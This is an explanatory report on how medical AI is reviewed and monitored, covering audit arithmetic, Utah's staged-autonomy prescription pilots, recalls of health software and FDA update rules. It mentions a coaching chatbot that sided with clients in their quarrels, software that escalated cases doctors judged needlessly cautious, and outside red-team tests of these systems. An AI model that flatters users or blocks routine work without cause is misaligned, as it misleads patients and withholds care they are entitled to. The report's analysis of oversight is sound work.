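If the true error rate were about 1.2%, an audit of 250 cases would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors. So 250 clean cases are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. For n clean cases, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. *Counting the Bandages* calls for about 3 ÷ q clean audits before anyone claims that review is unnecessary, where q is the error rate below which skipping it would be acceptable. For an acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000,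 that means 3,000 cases.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance that 250 cases show none | Chance that 3,000 cases show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 74% |

A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in a review of 250 cases. Among a million users, it would affect about 1,000 people.

A pass mark for agreement has a similar weakness. Requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 cases allows at most 4 disagreements. If doctors really disagree with the software 3% of the time, they would disagree on 7.5 cases on average, but the software would still pass by luck about 13% of the time. A maker allowed one retry would have about a 24% chance of passing. With 1,000 cases, the chance of passing on the first attempt falls to about 2%.

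This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. If reviewers notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true serious error rate of about 2.4%. The arithmetic also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250, but makers often begin with simple cases.

### The case against reviewing every output

Scult and colleagues, who oversaw Grow Therapy's AI coach, argue that rare errors become harder to watch for as the software improves. The reviewer mostly waits for a failure instead of constantly exercising judgement, as they would with poor software, and could miss a serious error after approving hundreds of conversations.

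They propose three layers of protection instead. The first, preventive design, comes before release. Clinical psychologists write the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests the coach on long simulated conversations, such as one in which a client asks about anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose. An outside firm also tries to make the coach break its rules. The other two layers are the live monitoring and the clinicians' reading of selected conversations, both described in the previous section.

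Clinicians reading a selection of conversations have found problems that message-by-message approval would probably miss. For example, they noticed that the coach was siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. Each reply could seem sympathetic, and the pattern was visible only over many turns. The company traced the problem partly to how much earlier conversation the model was using, and the scores improved after it reduced the amount.

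The people making this argument run the product, and they don't report how many harmful conversations their system missed. They report that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but that figure comes from the company's automated scoring, and there was no comparison group.

The scoring model matters because it helps decide what clinicians read. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that such models often agree moderately or strongly with experts, but that reliability varies greatly between tasks. The model that Chen and colleagues used was too strict. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for their physicians.

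Another objection is that sampling finds rare harm late. If 1 conversation in 10,000 did serious harm, Grow Therapy's 350,000 conversations over ten months would include about 35 harmful ones. Clinicians who read a random 1% would have about a 30% chance of seeing any of them. However rare the harm is, an average of 100 harmful conversations take place for each one that a 1% sample picks up. Reading flagged conversations improves the odds only for harms that the software can recognise.

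Reviewers' lapses don't show that full review is worse than sampling. A tired doctor who reads every case and catches 4 harmful ones in 10 still catches about forty times as many as a perfect doctor who reads a random 1% of cases. To establish that sampling is better, Scult and colleagues would have to show that full review leads to less care in the rest of the system, or that the clinicians' hours would prevent more harm elsewhere. The second is plausible for a coaching app that helps people practise skills between therapy sessions, but much less so for software that sets insulin doses.

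*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining the methods according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for the rest. For Carol, a doctor might approve any large change to her insulin settings, while clinicians read only a sample of her meal plans.

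## Prescription renewals without a doctor: the Utah pilots

A regulator can also tie the amount of review to a product's track record. At first, a doctor approves everything the software does, and the regulator reduces supervision after each batch of cases the software passes. Utah is trying this arrangement, called staged autonomy, for repeat prescriptions, which the law normally allows only licensed clinicians to issue.

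In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office signed such an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the terms. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), published by the Utah Department of Commerce in January, calls the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country.

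Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", but in January a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Renewals without that approval were planned for a later stage.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose Carol lives in Utah, her blood pressure drug is lisinopril, and her tablets run out on Friday. Lisinopril is among the roughly 190 drugs that Doctronic can renew, so she can ask for more online. It would cost her $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps:

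1. Carol opens an account, and an outside company checks her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If her doctor has changed the dose since, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or changes in her health. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and any blood tests she should have had.
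5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
6. Her pharmacy receives a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, with a label showing that it came from an AI system.

Carol can ask for a human doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send the prescription back to one of Doctronic's physicians. The software also has to escalate cases with conflicting information or signs of a complication from the drug.

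The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. It also cannot renew injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, or controlled substances such as opioids and many sedatives. Carol would still need a clinician for both of her insulins because they are injected. After a limited number of renewals, she would have to see a clinician in person or by video. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even when that physician has approved only the software's general protocol and has never read Carol's case.

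### The stages and their pass marks

Utah has since admitted a second company, Legion Health, whose software renews only psychiatric drugs patients already take, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce has published pass marks for Legion, whereas Doctronic's signed agreement lists the rates the company must measure but sets no pass marks.

| Stage | When a doctor reviews | Doctronic's signed agreement | Legion Health |
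|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% |
| 2 | Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |
| 3 | Afterwards, a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random monthly sample |

Legion's pass marks allow at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. The second test is harder to pass by luck, but patients will already have their tablets before it takes place. That may be acceptable for most repeat prescriptions, because a doctor who reads the case within a few days can still phone a patient who has taken three unsuitable tablets out of ninety.

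Legion's software must also stop and pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. It is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives).

Published accounts differ on how many renewals doctors review in the second stage of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the figure as 10%. But the signed agreement requires doctors to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and state officials said in April that clinician review in this stage "is required soon after the prescription is issued". A 10% sample matches the third stage, so the article probably confused the two stages.

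The first stage has also changed since the signing. The original rule let Doctronic advance after 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines has to pass separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, most of the 250 patients could have been renewing blood pressure tablets, and the software could then have renewed antidepressants and blood thinners without a doctor's prior review. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If each class counts as a group, the whole list can advance only after doctors have done at least 2,250 prior reviews.

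The office says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances. No rate has been published for Doctronic, so outsiders cannot check whether the company has met it.

### Nine months of results

Doctronic's proposal for the pilot cites a study in which the software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video and chat visits. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded the company, co-wrote it. The study also measured a different task from renewing prescriptions. Agreement on how to treat a sore throat is weak evidence that the software can judge whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

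The state published a first update after about three months, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its software and its doctors disagreed, and rated the risk to patients as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary patients. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

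The results for the first five months came out in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious.

Reports say doctors agreed with either 91% or 97% of the renewals the software recommended. According to Fierce Healthcare, of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, for the other 9. A second doctor reviewed those 9 and approved 6. The 97% figure counts renewals approved by either doctor.

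The 91% is the fairer figure. The second doctor read only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the software's score. If the second doctor had also read the other 91, they might have questioned some of those. The state's comparison between doctors has a similar problem. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a useful benchmark if two doctors had read the same random sample. Among the cases that went to a second doctor, the two doctors mostly disagreed, so their rate of agreement is a low standard for the software to match.

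Neither figure would have met Legion's terms, which allow at most 4 disagreements in 250 cases. At 91% agreement there would be 22 or 23, and at 97% there would be 7 or 8. If escalations that doctors considered unnecessary also count as disagreements, the doctors agreed with about 85% of all the software's decisions (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). But an unnecessary escalation is a much smaller mistake than an unsafe renewal, and the office described the caution as welcome in a new system.

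Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients the software now sends to a doctor needlessly, but it would weaken the evidence from the first stage, because the reviewed cases came from the more cautious version. Even software that has passed a batch should probably repeat at least part of the test after such a change. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, makes a related point about "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start.

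The latest figures come from reports that Doctronic sent to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October, according to Nonalgorithmic. Patients made 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the software and had safety concerns.

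Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May report. The two figures probably cover different groups. The 72% appears to cover only requests that reached a decision, whereas the 2,317 may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list.

If the 13 flagged cases were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, more than 2% of those renewals were flagged. In the first stage, a doctor could stop each flagged case before it reached the pharmacy. At the same rate, 1,000 renewals in the third stage would contain about 22 such cases, and a sample of 5% to 10% would include one or two of them.

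All of these results come from Doctronic. Its own physicians did the reviews that produced the 91% and 97% figures, and it has publicly claimed that there were no adverse events. The state is now checking the data with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

### Deciding without the medical record

The software escalates a case when its rules detect a problem in the information it has. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026 that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). They found no evidence in the public documents that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

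Carol's lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing, so doctors use a blood test to check potassium and kidney function. Suppose last month's test was abnormal and the clinic left her a voicemail that she hasn't heard. The pharmacy database still lists the prescription as active. Carol feels well and truthfully tells the chatbot that her health hasn't changed. The software follows every rule and renews the drug for 90 days. A doctor approving the request in the first stage would make the same mistake unless they could see the test result.

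The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) answers this objection by arguing that ordinary care often has the same gaps. Emergency departments prescribe without a patient's full history, and covering doctors approve queues of renewals with little review of each one. Utah law already lets a pharmacist refill many drugs once without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concedes that these comparisons are limited, because the emergency doctor can examine the patient and the pharmacist may know them. It also accepts that past records are most informative in long-term illness, the area Doctronic works in.

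The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a video visit, but decided against it. It cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the requirement would exclude many of them. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both options by the second visit and write down why a patient declines.

The office's argument that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most is less convincing, because the same memorandum calls for extra checks on several drugs that were still on the list. It proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban answer questions about bleeding at every renewal and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. The software would no longer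 be able to renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Flecainide has since been removed, as has butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the programme immediately. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that a doctor who renews a drug also checks whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

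The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, and it offered the board a role in reviewing the data. In a separate statement to KUER, reported in *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, the department attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and said that the law had not required it to consult the board.

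The state's answer was reasonable for April, when a doctor checked renewals before they reached the pharmacy. It does not settle the board's objection to the later stages, because the programme is meant to test whether that check can be relaxed. The American College of Physicians put the issue more precisely when it urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. By that standard, the first stage could continue, but the company's own data would not be enough to justify moving beyond it.

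Daniel Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah and has a medical degree, thinks the state should stop the programme and redesign it. He told KUER that flaws in how Doctronic collects data could harm patients and produce poor evidence. Mello is less critical, and in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) she counts the physician review and the automatic escalation among "meaningful safeguards".

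The strongest argument for the pilot is that patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medication. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office cites research linking missed medication to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If Carol has to wait three weeks, she can either go without blood pressure tablets for that time or get a renewal from software that has no access to her kidney results. For most people on a stable dose, the renewal is probably safer.

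That figure overstates what faster renewals could prevent, though. Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including cost. The service also can't help anyone who has never had a prescription for the drug. The programme will have to show that people who use it miss fewer tablets than similar people who don't, which is difficult because those who sign up for an online renewal may be more determined than most to keep taking their medicine.

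Nonalgorithmic quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, telling the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. His experience is a good reason to limit consecutive renewals, as the agreement does in general terms, but a weaker reason to refuse a single 30-day supply to someone with an appointment next month.

### The October pilots

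In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, which could later provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic and Legion do. Expect Fitness will assess patients and recommend exercises, including after childbirth.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than the others because its software will diagnose acne and recommend a new treatment. The software may recommend only creams and gels such as tretinoin, and its hard stops exclude severe cases and anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription. The pilot can apply for lighter review only after hundreds of cases in which doctors have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and it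 has missed no hard stops.

Nolla's 95% threshold is lower than Legion's 98%, although diagnosis is the harder task, partly because the wrong acne cream does much less damage than the wrong decision about an antidepressant. Doctors may also disagree more about a rash than about a repeat prescription, in which case a 98% threshold could fail software that is as good as they are. The separate rule on hard stops is useful because a high average can hide a few dangerous cases. A severe adverse event pauses the autonomous stages and returns the product to full physician review.

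*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also added outside evaluators to examine new proposals. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will test the safeguards and read decision logs with patients' names removed. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the expanded programme. The dispute over 91% and 97% would have mattered less if reviewers like these had examined Doctronic's first 250 cases.

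Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The office's October guidance does not list any group of medicines that has reached the second stage. The company's twelve-month term was due to end that month, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on 19 November, so the office presumably extended it.

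## Finding and correcting errors after release

Even if Doctronic's software gets through the first two stages in Utah without a serious error, a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would have an 88% chance of not appearing among the 1,250 patients reviewed. Later patients may also be older or sicker than the first ones, the company may change the software, and the pharmacy database may change its data format. No test before release can cover all of this, so someone has to keep looking for errors in products already in use.

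Errors often take a long time to surface. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. They had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a published clinical study and 7.8% of those without. The type of product may explain part of that gap, because devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. Most of the 903 devices were radiology tools used by trained staff in hospitals.

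### A heart calculator that gave wrong scores for seven years

TPP, a British company, supplies GP practices with a records system called SystmOne. The system included QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, and filled in the calculator's fields from the patient's record. SystmOne and QRISK2 used different codes for diagnoses, so the software had to translate between them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool lacked some codes even before TPP built it in, and translation errors made the problem worse. QRISK2's formula was correct, and doctors who cleared the fields and typed in the patient's details got the right score, as did anyone who used the QRISK website. Validating the model on millions of records therefore could not have revealed the fault.

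David Geddes wrote in a letter from NHS England to practices (*In full*) that TPP had identified the errors in its cardiovascular risk calculator in April 2016, and that scores dating back to 2009 might be wrong. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up warnings about the tool had been appearing for some months before that. TPP alerted practices on 29 April but left the calculator running. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that TPP switched it off in May on the orders of the medical devices regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA (2016) announced on 9 June that TPP had fixed the problem.

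The MHRA described the number of patients affected as limited, while TPP put it at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most of the errors were small, but they mattered when they moved someone across a treatment threshold. If a patient's true risk was 12% but SystmOne showed 9%, their doctor may never have mentioned statins. NHS England gave the highest priority to people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. It also asked practices to look for people on statins whose new score was below 10%.

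Doctors could not fully undo the error. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a rise from 9% to 12% might reflect the bug, changes in the patient since the first score, or both. Statins also lower cholesterol, so nobody could tell what the score of a patient already taking one would have been without it. Geddes's letter suggested explaining this to patients and letting them choose between staying on the statin and trying a period without it.

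Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices received £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected record they reviewed, and the NHS traced patients who had moved to practices with other systems. Any new treatment had to start by 31 October 2017, more than 16 months after the software fix. Neither the regulator's notice nor NHS England's instructions include an estimate of how many heart attacks or strokes the wrong scores may have caused.

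### Two recalls of insulin apps

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that users can control from a phone. In 2023, its Android app had a fault in the box for changing a dose. If a user typed .3 instead of 0.3, the app could ignore the decimal point and show 3 units. Typing .20 could produce 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose. The app displayed the wrong dose for the user to confirm, then delivered it. A maximum dose limit would not have caught every error, because 3 units is an ordinary dose for many adults.

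Insulet learned of the fault from users. Its *Medical Device Correction* (2023), dated 30 November, told them to type a zero first and to check the dose before confirming it, and said they could safely keep using the app. Insulet released a corrected version on 7 December, and after 20 December the old one stopped working until the user updated it. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* puts the recall in the most serious class and lists 28,919 devices, 2 injuries and no deaths. The recall was a correction, so users did not have to return anything.

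Two years later, Insulet had to correct a similar fault in its iPhone app. If a user pressed on a field to magnify it while typing a single digit, the digit could appear twice, so 6 became 66. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) lists 174,013 units.

The harm in the 2024 recall of Tandem's t:connect app came from an update to a working product. The app lets users view and partly control the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump. Version 2.7 for iPhones, released on 12 February, could crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart sent more Bluetooth traffic to the pump and drained its battery, so the pump could shut down early and stop delivering insulin. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 devices and, by mid-April, 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

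On 26 March, Tandem told users to install version 2.7.1 and charge the pump before going to sleep. By August, it had found that batteries might still be draining after that update, and it released version 2.8.2. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem wrote to users again on 9 October, asking them to delete and reinstall version 2.8.2, by which time the correction had taken almost eight months.

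How easy each fault was to see probably explains much of the difference in how soon someone noticed it. A pump that has stopped working is obvious, and a tenfold insulin overdose makes a person ill within hours. But a heart risk score of 9% looks as believable as one of 12%, and a patient given the wrong score may have no symptoms for years.

### What monitoring involves

The most direct way to monitor an app after release is to compare its predictions with users' outcomes, which repeats the calibration check on the people who use it. If an app gives a 4% chance of dangerously low glucose on each of 10,000 nights and sensors record 600 lows instead of about 400, it needs recalibrating. Carol could not detect this from 100 nights of her own data, because she would expect 4 lows and could easily have 6 by chance.

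Comparing predicted risks with outcomes is harder when users follow the app's advice. If a user eats a snack because the app warned of low blood sugar, the low may never happen, and the predicted risk will look too high. The maker therefore needs to know whether users acted on the advice. For a ten-year heart risk score, waiting for outcomes takes too long to protect current users.

Drift measures give an earlier warning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome. The 4% yearly fall in heart disease and stroke described earlier is an example, because a woman with the same answers as Carol had a lower risk in 2015 than in 1998. Covariate shift is a change in who the users are, as when an app tested on people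 in their sixties becomes popular with people in their thirties.

A maker can watch for covariate shift without knowing any outcomes, by comparing users' ages, readings and missing answers with those in the test data. The same comparison can expose broken data feeds. For example, if the share of users with recorded diabetes halves overnight, a coding fault is the likely reason. This check would have helped less with QRISK2 if the fault was there from the start, because there would have been no period without the fault to compare with. Retyping a few hundred patients' details into the QRISK2 website each year and comparing the scores would have been a better test.

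Medical guidance also changes while the software stays the same. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations and gave them the updated text. Even the strongest model fully applied revisions 20.1 percentage points less often than it recognised them. Two clinicians assessed 300 responses, of which 144 had applied a revision incompletely, and judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. A company that loads a new guideline into its chatbot therefore has to check the chatbot's advice again.

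After any update, the maker should rerun its old tests as well as test the new feature. Physicians who review a sample of cases can also find problems that nobody wrote a test for.

### Why incident reports miss bad advice

Regulators also rely on people to report harm. In the United States, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into MAUDE, an FDA database that grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a break is easy to recognise as a device problem.

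It is hard to tell from a single case whether a predicted probability was wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. The software may have malfunctioned, or the patient may be one of the 20% expected not to have the disease. Poor calibration shows up only across many patients, so a single patient's report would not reveal it.

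Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices in MAUDE, the US database of medical device problems. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a glucose monitor with an app, accounted for 594 of them. None of the reports included the place where the event happened, and 32% lacked the date. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device, so the 275 reports about the glucose monitor could reflect a bad product, a popular one or a manufacturer that reports problems diligently. In the data from Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the European safety notices they searched, though some may have been listed under other names.

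For advice, the bigger problem is that the patient may not know software was at fault. Suppose that at two in the morning the chatbot tells Carol to rest, and at nine an ambulance collects her with a heart attack. The hospital records a heart attack. Nobody there has a reason to ask what she typed into her phone, and she may think she simply waited too long. If 1,000 people were seriously harmed this way, one in ten connected the harm with the chatbot, and one in ten of those reported it, the maker would get 10 reports.

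People whom an app sends to hospital needlessly find out the same night and can complain. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to these complaints could therefore increase under-triage without noticing while it reduces over-triage. Makers of chatbots that the law doesn't treat as medical devices have no duty to file incident reports.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter on changes to their training data, their users and their product's performance, instead of waiting for incidents. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, which gives hospitals their own reporting channel. It also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of tracking AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also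 wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a tool off. Such a rule could have helped the practices using SystmOne in April 2016. Neither measure would cover advice that Carol gets at home.

### How makers control updates

In the United States, a maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance, along with the original product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan: a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed beforehand, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025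 with the same three parts.

Suppose the maker of Carol's mealtime calculator wants to retrain the part that estimates her carbohydrate factor. Its FDA-authorised plan for updates could require the new estimates to fall within 10% of specialists' choices in 95% of test cases in each age group. If the retrained version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. Releasing a version that fails would depart from the plan, and selling it would generally be illegal. A significant change outside the plan, such as dosing for pregnant women, would probably need a new application. The FDA also recommends telling users that the product has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

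A plan of this kind protects patients only from the failures its tests are designed to detect. A test of dose accuracy would have missed the fault in Tandem's app, which drained batteries. Releasing an update to a small group first would help. Tandem had about 2.6 reported injuries per 1,000 devices, so a trial release to 1,000 users would probably have produced some complaints about batteries before the other 85,000 were at risk.

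### Chatbots that change without notice

These controls depend on the maker knowing when its product has changed. Many health chatbots run on another company's language model, which that company can change without any action by the app maker. The people who tested the chatbot may not be told either. As described earlier, OpenAI replaced the version of ChatGPT Health that the Mount Sinai team had tested before other researchers could examine it.

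A model may change even when its version number does not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how strongly GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced the preferences of AI agents. In May 2026, the influence averaged 1.18 on the study's scale over eight runs. In June, the same procedure on the same dated version of GPT-4o gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update. This is a single, non-medical case, and the evidence for an update is indirect.

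An app maker can detect harmful changes in its chatbot's model by sending it a fixed set of test messages every day. Suppose the chatbot normally misses 2% of emergencies and an overnight change raises this to 10%. With 50 emergency messages a day and an alarm at four misses, the maker has about a 75% chance of catching the change on the first day, with a false alarm roughly every two months. With 200 messages and an alarm at nine misses, the chance is above 99%, with about as many false alarms. The tests cover only the kinds of emergency in the test set, and the maker still needs another model or a human service to switch to.

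The FDA raised the problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options, which include repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples and monitoring for drift. Model developers could also file confidential information about their models with the FDA, for it to use when reviewing products built on them. The filing would be voluntary. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper has no legal force. It drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

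Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing rules require retesting after a design change, but generative AI can drift without one. She also doubts the proposal to accept weaker initial evidence in exchange for later monitoring, because in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to allow this. Her caution seems justified for advice about emergencies, where outcomes are hard to trace and monitoring would have to supply most of the evidence.

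Correcting a chatbot does not correct the advice it has already given. After the QRISK2 error, practices could find the affected patients from the scores in their records, and a GP could phone each one. Suppose an update makes a chatbot miss asthma emergencies, and a test reveals the fault the next day. The company can restore the old version for future users. To warn people who used the faulty version, it would need to have kept their conversations, know which version answered them and have a way to reach them, though some may not have given a name.

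## When a health app is regulated as a medical device

Medical device law provides for recalls, injury reports and authorised plans for updates, so these apply to a health app only if the app is a medical device. That depends mainly on the app's intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for.

US law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other things. Suppose two companies sell identical wrist trackers, and both trackers show Carol a blood pressure of 148/92. The one sold to show people whether their blood pressure is too high is a device, but the one sold to show how well they recover from exercise may not be.

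This makes some sense, because a product can only be accurate enough for a particular purpose. An error of 10 points hardly matters to someone following a trend over a year of training, but it could lead a doctor to prescribe Carol another drug she doesn't need. The weakness is that users decide for themselves what to do with a number. Carol could use the exercise tracker to judge whether her blood pressure tablets work.

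A disclaimer alone does not exempt a health app from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that the agency also considers a product's advertising, interface and functions. An app that calculates insulin doses is not a wellness product, even if its maker calls it one.

In the United States, a health app falls into one of three regulatory categories. It may fall outside the definition of a medical device. It may be a device for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. Or the FDA may actively regulate it, which usually means the maker needs clearance before selling it.

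### Blood pressure on a wellness tracker

Until January 2026, the FDA treated any estimate of blood pressure as medical because it considered such estimates "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a wearables company, for selling its Blood Pressure Insights feature without clearance. The FDA cited the feature's daily estimates and "medical grade" insights as evidence of a medical purpose, National Law Review reports.

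The FDA changed its position in the wellness guidance it issued on 6 January 2026. In *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, the law firm Blank Rome calls this a step back from the WHOOP letter. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin, replace a cleared device, serve to diagnose or manage a disease, or prompt a specific medical action. If it shows values like those doctors use, the maker must also have validated them. The maker's own tests can be enough, and the FDA doesn't intend to examine them before sale.

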